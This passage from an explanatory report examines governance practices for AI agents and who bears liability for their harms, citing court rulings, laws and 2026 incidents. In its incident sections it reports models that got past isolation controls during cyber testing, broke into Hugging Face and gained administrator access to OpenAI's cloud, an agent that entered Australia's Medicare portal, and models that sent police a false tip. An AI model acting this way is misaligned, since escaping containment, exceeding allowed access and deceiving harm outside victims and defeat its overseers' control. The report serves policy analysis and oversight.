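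*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, sensibly calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The table above shows why a long task needs testing as a whole, but a deployer can't use it to predict how often a particular agent will fail. Extrapolating from easier tests is also risky. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20.

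### Limits, approvals and defaults

When testing cannot establish that an agent is reliable, Shavit and colleagues want deployers and users to rely more on the other practices, starting with human approval. Some decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. For these, the deployer should make the agent wait for the user's approval before it acts. Other actions should be off limits altogether, and Shavit and colleagues suggest controlling weapons may be one of them. A deployer can also make an agent "time out" periodically until a human has reviewed its work and reauthorised it.

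The main difficulty with requiring approval is that users may not know enough to understand what they are approving, and may rubber-stamp actions if they have to approve many quickly. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* asks whether minimum review times would help, and whether some acts, such as forming a contract, should always need approval. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, and the paper predicts that fixed restrictions will become less effective as agenticness increases. A member of Shavit's audience proposed letting users set their own spending limits, as they might for cash withdrawals, and Shavit liked the idea.

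Default behaviours apply when nobody has given a specific instruction. Model developers can train a model to assume, for example, that users prefer it not to spend their money, and to choose the least disruptive way of reaching a goal. Users could overrule many of these defaults. Developers and deployers can also have the agent ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Either default might have prevented the agent from buying the ticket.

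An agent that asks too many questions is tiresome, and the answers may contain private information. It is also unclear which defaults to require and which should take precedence when two conflict. Shavit warned against making the list too long, because regulation or insurance might one day depend on it.

### Showing and checking the work

Legibility means the deployer shows the user what the agent is doing and why. The deployer can display the model's written reasoning, the information it receives from tools and other agents, and a ledger of its actions. Reading a ledger slows the agent down less than approving every step, but the user sees an action only after it has happened. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* therefore says that actions users review afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

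A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its decision. Asking the model to explain the decision later does not solve this, because the explanation is likely to be made up. The written reasoning may also be far too long to read, with thousands of words for a single action.

A second AI system can monitor the agent automatically, comparing its reasoning and actions with the user's goals much faster and more cheaply than a human could. Shavit called this practice, automatic monitoring, in many ways the most promising of the seven. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that there is often something for a monitor to find. They studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and in 72% of them the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the sample contained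 no successful ones, so the study could not measure how often a monitor would raise false alarms.

Monitoring has drawbacks. Using the same model as both agent and monitor may at least double the computing bill. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss errors, and competition on price may tempt deployers to monitor less. A monitor similar to the agent may also share its weaknesses. Shavit welcomed a suggestion from the audience that users could choose another company's model to check the agent's work. Monitoring can also expose private data, lead users to censor themselves, or become a tool of centralised control.

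### Tracing and stopping an agent

Attributability means people can trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for them. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier linked to its user, similar to a business registration. A bank could demand the identifier before a transaction, while agents in less risky settings could remain anonymous. In the talk, Shavit suggested building on the certificate authorities that already verify websites' identities.

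Criminals would have strong reasons to fake such identifiers. The scheme also does little for people who never deal with the agent directly, such as victims of a hacker who used it to develop an attack. Current practice is far from this scheme. Staufer and colleagues found that most agents do not even disclose to users or third parties by default that they are AI.

Interruptibility is the ability to turn an agent off. The deployer should ensure that the user can always stop the agent, either completely or for one kind of action, for instance by withdrawing its access to a bank account. Any agents it has started must stop too. Developers and deployers should generally make the agent prioritize a graceful shutdown on request over its other goals, although the paper allows exceptions, such as an agent assisting in a life-threatening emergency.

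Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If a user stops an agent that has invited two of the five people needed for a meeting, someone has to tell those two that it is no longer being arranged. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes that agents prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that sends the message automatically, but this becomes harder as the work becomes more complex. Some actions have no fallback, and Shavit said that people must generally either decide in advance not to let an agent take them or accept that they cannot safely turn it off.

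If a user cannot or will not stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the compute provider could. Either might share responsibility for serious ongoing harm that it could have halted. To stop an agent, they would need to know roughly what is running on their systems, which raises privacy problems. The paper asks how little information would be enough, and what rules would prevent companies from shutting down harmless agents.

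### What the authors do not claim

Shavit and colleagues say they are not prescribing how to divide responsibility among their three roles. More responsibility may fall on the user when a hospital doctor uses an agent to diagnose patients, and more may fall on the deployer when a company sells a similar agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

The paper also leaves out two large subjects: cybersecurity, including how to stop attackers from hijacking agents, and how to train a model to be capable and to follow its user's goals. It says cybersecurity will probably need new practices. Training methods were changing too quickly to expect agreement on best practices, and developers could not guarantee how a model would behave.

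This second omission weakens the answer to the plane-ticket case. The authors' first remedy is for the developer to build a model that follows instructions better, but none of the seven practices sets a standard for that. A developer could release a model that has sensible defaults but often misunderstands its users, and it would be hard to name a practice the developer had failed to follow.

The authors intend the seven practices to work in layers, so that one may catch what another misses. They say that even all seven together are not enough to fully mitigate the risks from the systems of 2023, let alone catastrophic risks from more advanced ones. They expect that society will need to agree on new practices as AI becomes more capable.

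### Effects beyond a single agent

The paper describes four problems that arise from many people using agents at once. Companies may adopt unreliable agents for fear that their competitors already have, as when software firms release unchecked code to keep up with one another. Agents may displace workers and benefit some people and firms much more than others. They may also shift the balance between attack and defence, for example by automating hacking but not the response to it. Finally, many agents may fail together because they share training data, methods or infrastructure. A lender whose chatbot fails on 1% of loan applications may need only a few staff to handle them, but those staff could not cope if every chatbot failed on the same day. According to the paper, the seven practices may help with these problems, but solving them will also take action across industries and society.

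OpenAI released a call for research proposals with the paper, asking for projects of three to eight months on the seven practices and these wider effects. Applications closed in January 2024, and by the talk that April the company had allocated the grants but was still waiting for results.

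## Who should answer for harm: arguments and cases since 2023

Under Shavit and colleagues' proposal, whoever departed from the agreed precautions answers for the harm. Two arguments from 2026 start from existing law instead. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that the law still has essential liability gaps for AI agents, especially concerning model developers. Osmond and Jego, who define an agent by its loop and tools, argue that fixed legal roles do not match who actually controls an agent.

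Osmond and Jego criticize the EU's AI Act, which divides duties between a "provider", who develops a system, and a "deployer", who uses it. If a company takes a freely downloadable model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, the company has done more than the model's maker to determine what the system can do. Osmond and Jego find no clear framework in the Act for attributing liability for the result.

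The Act is less rigid than they suggest. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. But many shopping and scheduling assistants probably fall outside the high-risk categories. Regulators enforce the Act's duties, while other laws cover compensation for victims.

Much of the disagreement comes down to who can prevent a harm most cheaply and who controls the agent's permissions.

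### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Suppose a shopping agent wrongly buys a $2,000 ticket once in every 10,000 sessions. The expected loss is 20 cents per session. If an approval step would prevent the mistake at a cost of 5 cents per session, and retraining the model would cost 30 cents, the deployer can prevent the loss most cheaply. (These figures are illustrative.)

Under negligence law, a court would ask whether the deployer had failed to take a reasonable precaution, and leaving out the 5-cent approval step looks unreasonable. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for the ticket however careful it had been. It would still add the step, because 5 cents is less than 20. The two rules differ mainly in who bears the remaining losses and who needs to know the costs. A negligence court has to work out which precautions were worth taking, while strict liability leaves that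 calculation to the deployer.

Few people yet agree on what reasonable care means for an agent. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while safety norms are still emerging. Baseline practices of the kind Shavit and colleagues propose would give courts a standard, but they could also protect careless companies if the industry succeeded in keeping that standard low.

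*Position: AI Agents & Liability* argues that research on a system's autonomy, complexity and adaptability can help define the standard of care by showing which harms are foreseeable and which precautions developers could reasonably take. Those properties closely resemble the components of agenticness, so the 2023 definition might help a court decide how much care to expect, though it cannot settle who owed that care.

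According to the think tank interface, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. A passenger who isn't driving can do little to prevent a crash, but the user of a software agent can often do more to prevent harm, because the user chooses the agent's goals and may decide which accounts it can access.

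### Who controls the permissions

Osmond and Jego say the original developer cannot foresee the particular steps an agent will take. But when an agent reads more personal data than it needs, they blame human design decisions, because someone failed to restrict its access. The two claims are compatible, because a company does not have to predict how an agent might misuse a database if it never gives the agent access to it.

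This is the best argument for putting responsibility on whoever grants access, who is often the deployer. It depends on the restrictions holding. Osmond and Jego describe an agent's purpose as "strictly bound" by its instructions and the tools it has. If a model can get past its restrictions, the company that trained it and the company that tested it and judged it safe to run both bear more responsibility for the harm.

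### What the law covers now

The Trump administration wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt existing law can do this. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it should be held responsible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

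Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can address much of the harm AI causes.

Two proposals in Congress differ on the standard of care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The 2023 paper left open who pays when everybody has followed the baseline and the agent still does harm, and under Trahan's draft it would be the developer.

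The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for injury, property damage and lost data. It would not cover a purely financial loss, such as an unwanted plane ticket, or compensate a company whose systems an agent had broken into.

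### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known ruling concerns a system with very little agenticness. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

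In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its website's chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

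Air Canada was the deployer and Moffatt was the user. The tribunal did not examine the role of whoever built the chatbot. The practice most clearly at issue was testing whether the system was suitable for its task. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. A deployer can therefore still be held responsible for an error that the user had the means to catch.

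The ruling supports Shavit and colleagues' principle that an AI system alone cannot be the accountable party. It is weak evidence about harder cases, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the airline was clearly best placed to correct its own website.

### Whom people blame

The public might have been more receptive to Air Canada's argument. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and US to read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI system from 0 to 100 on several measures, including how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

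In the first study, with 50 participants, the user asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and the user 42. The second study divided about 160 people among three versions of the story:

| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
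| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Most of the responsibility moved to the AI once it chose the method. Letting it also choose the goal did not significantly change how far people saw it as the cause. Blame may therefore not rise smoothly with agenticness, even if agenticness is a continuum.

In further studies, when the human and the AI swapped roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story included the AI's developer, participants saw the developer as a major cause too. They then assigned less responsibility to the user, but no less to the AI.

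The participants rated one fictional crime, and a real court would hear evidence and legal instructions. Still, they put most of the blame on the AI, the one party with no money to compensate anyone. A defendant could try to exploit that intuition, but since January 2026 a California law called AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). A plaintiff must still work out which of those parties to hold liable.

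### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced some safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, but they got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

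The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face did its own investigation, and The Record reports that usage restrictions on the first models the company tried blocked its forensic work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

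OpenAI developed the models, deployed them with tools and set their task, so it held all three roles in the 2023 paper, and Hugging Face held none. The difficulties of dividing blame therefore do not arise in this case.

Several of the seven practices were relevant to the case, including testing. OpenAI was checking how much harm its models could enable, as Shavit and colleagues recommend, and the test itself caused the harm. OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

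Limits on what the agents could do failed when the models left their test environment. Monitoring failed too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the testing, agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. Attributability failed inside OpenAI, which did not at first know that its own agents were behind the attack, and the ability to switch an agent off is of little use to people who don't know they need to.

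OpenAI's later tests suggest that the software around the models mattered a great deal. CyberScoop quotes the company's finding that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. An automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This supports Osmond and Jego's emphasis on what people build around a model. But the models got past restrictions that their operator had set, so responsibility cannot rest only with whoever grants the permissions.

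Redress came mostly through negotiation and public pressure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources for cyber defence and for full details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its leading models without the usual filters. In August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more information, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

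### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI was the developer, and the Australian government and Hugging Face were outsiders with no control over the agent. Of the paper's seven practices, limits on access and automatic monitoring are the two that might have prevented or shortened the breach. The Australian government would not have learned of it any sooner under any of the seven.

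### What the 2023 list lacked

Shavit and colleagues deliberately left out cybersecurity, and the two breaches show how much that omission matters. Their seven practices mainly help the people who run or use an agent keep it on task. They provide little guidance on how to contain an agent during a test, or what a company owes to strangers whose systems the agent enters. Jahangir notes that the recent debate about responsibility extends to harm during testing, before a product has any customers.

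The list also doesn't include a duty to report incidents. Users can see what an agent did in an activity log, and an identifier may help a victim trace the agent, but neither requires a company to tell anyone what went wrong.

Legislators have started to fill this gap for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

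A three-month silence like the one in the Medicare case would far exceed either deadline, if the incident counted. It might not, because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident largely concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and a breach with minor direct effects could fall outside it. The reports also go to the state, so the victim may still not hear promptly.

The federal government has made a broader demand with less legal detail. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, Stanciuc reports. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing.

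### OpenAI's later safeguards and proposals

OpenAI's consumer agents now have several of the safeguards its researchers described in 2023. In September 2026 the company launched Dots, always-on agents that work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists permissions, action reviews and approvals among the controls, and its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules for setting preferences about what a Dot may do and a separate check before it acts. Users can also follow a Dot's work.

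These closely match the 2023 paper's practices on approval, monitoring and legibility. Protected workspaces and secure sign-ins go beyond that paper, which left out such security measures. OpenAI's descriptions cover what it says it built, but not how often the checks fail.

Custom rules also make blame harder to assign. If a user allows a Dot to spend freely and it buys the wrong ticket, the user would probably bear more of the fault under the 2023 test. That seems fair only if the user could understand what the rule allowed. OpenAI built the model, runs the agent and designed the menu of rules, so it may still be the party that can prevent most mistakes at the lowest cost.

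OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers isolating models during research and closely monitoring them when staff use them internally before release. It also has a section on incident response and disclosure. The 2023 paper concentrated on agents working for users, but the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a model can do serious harm before it has any users.

In October, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that would spread legal duties more widely, along with an appeal to strengthen defences before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. In the blueprint, OpenAI asks governments to require model developers, inference providers (services that host and run models), deployers and users to "secure the systems they control". The 2023 paper counted serving a model as part of the deployer's role and treated the compute provider as a last resort for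 stopping an agent.

Tying duties to control comes close to what Osmond and Jego want, and it suits a company that runs someone else's model in a loop. It is less helpful when control overlaps. A Dot runs on a computer that OpenAI provides and works through accounts that the user connected, so OpenAI and the user could each be said to control part of it. The proposal also concerns security, so it does not settle who compensates a victim. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing duties among four parties, since it is often the most visible defendant.

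Attributability has gained support across the industry. OpenAI's August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks for agents' identities to be traceable and accountable. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

### What developers disclose

Courts and insurers can apply a standard of reasonable care more easily if they know what careful developers normally do. The latest AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, shows that little of this information is public. The index records the same details for each agent, drawn from public sources and correspondence with the developers.

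The index found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. It predates the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some companies' habits. At the outset, unpublished tests are no more useful than no tests to a plaintiff trying to prove negligence, because the evidence of what the company did and what its competitors do is in the companies' own files.
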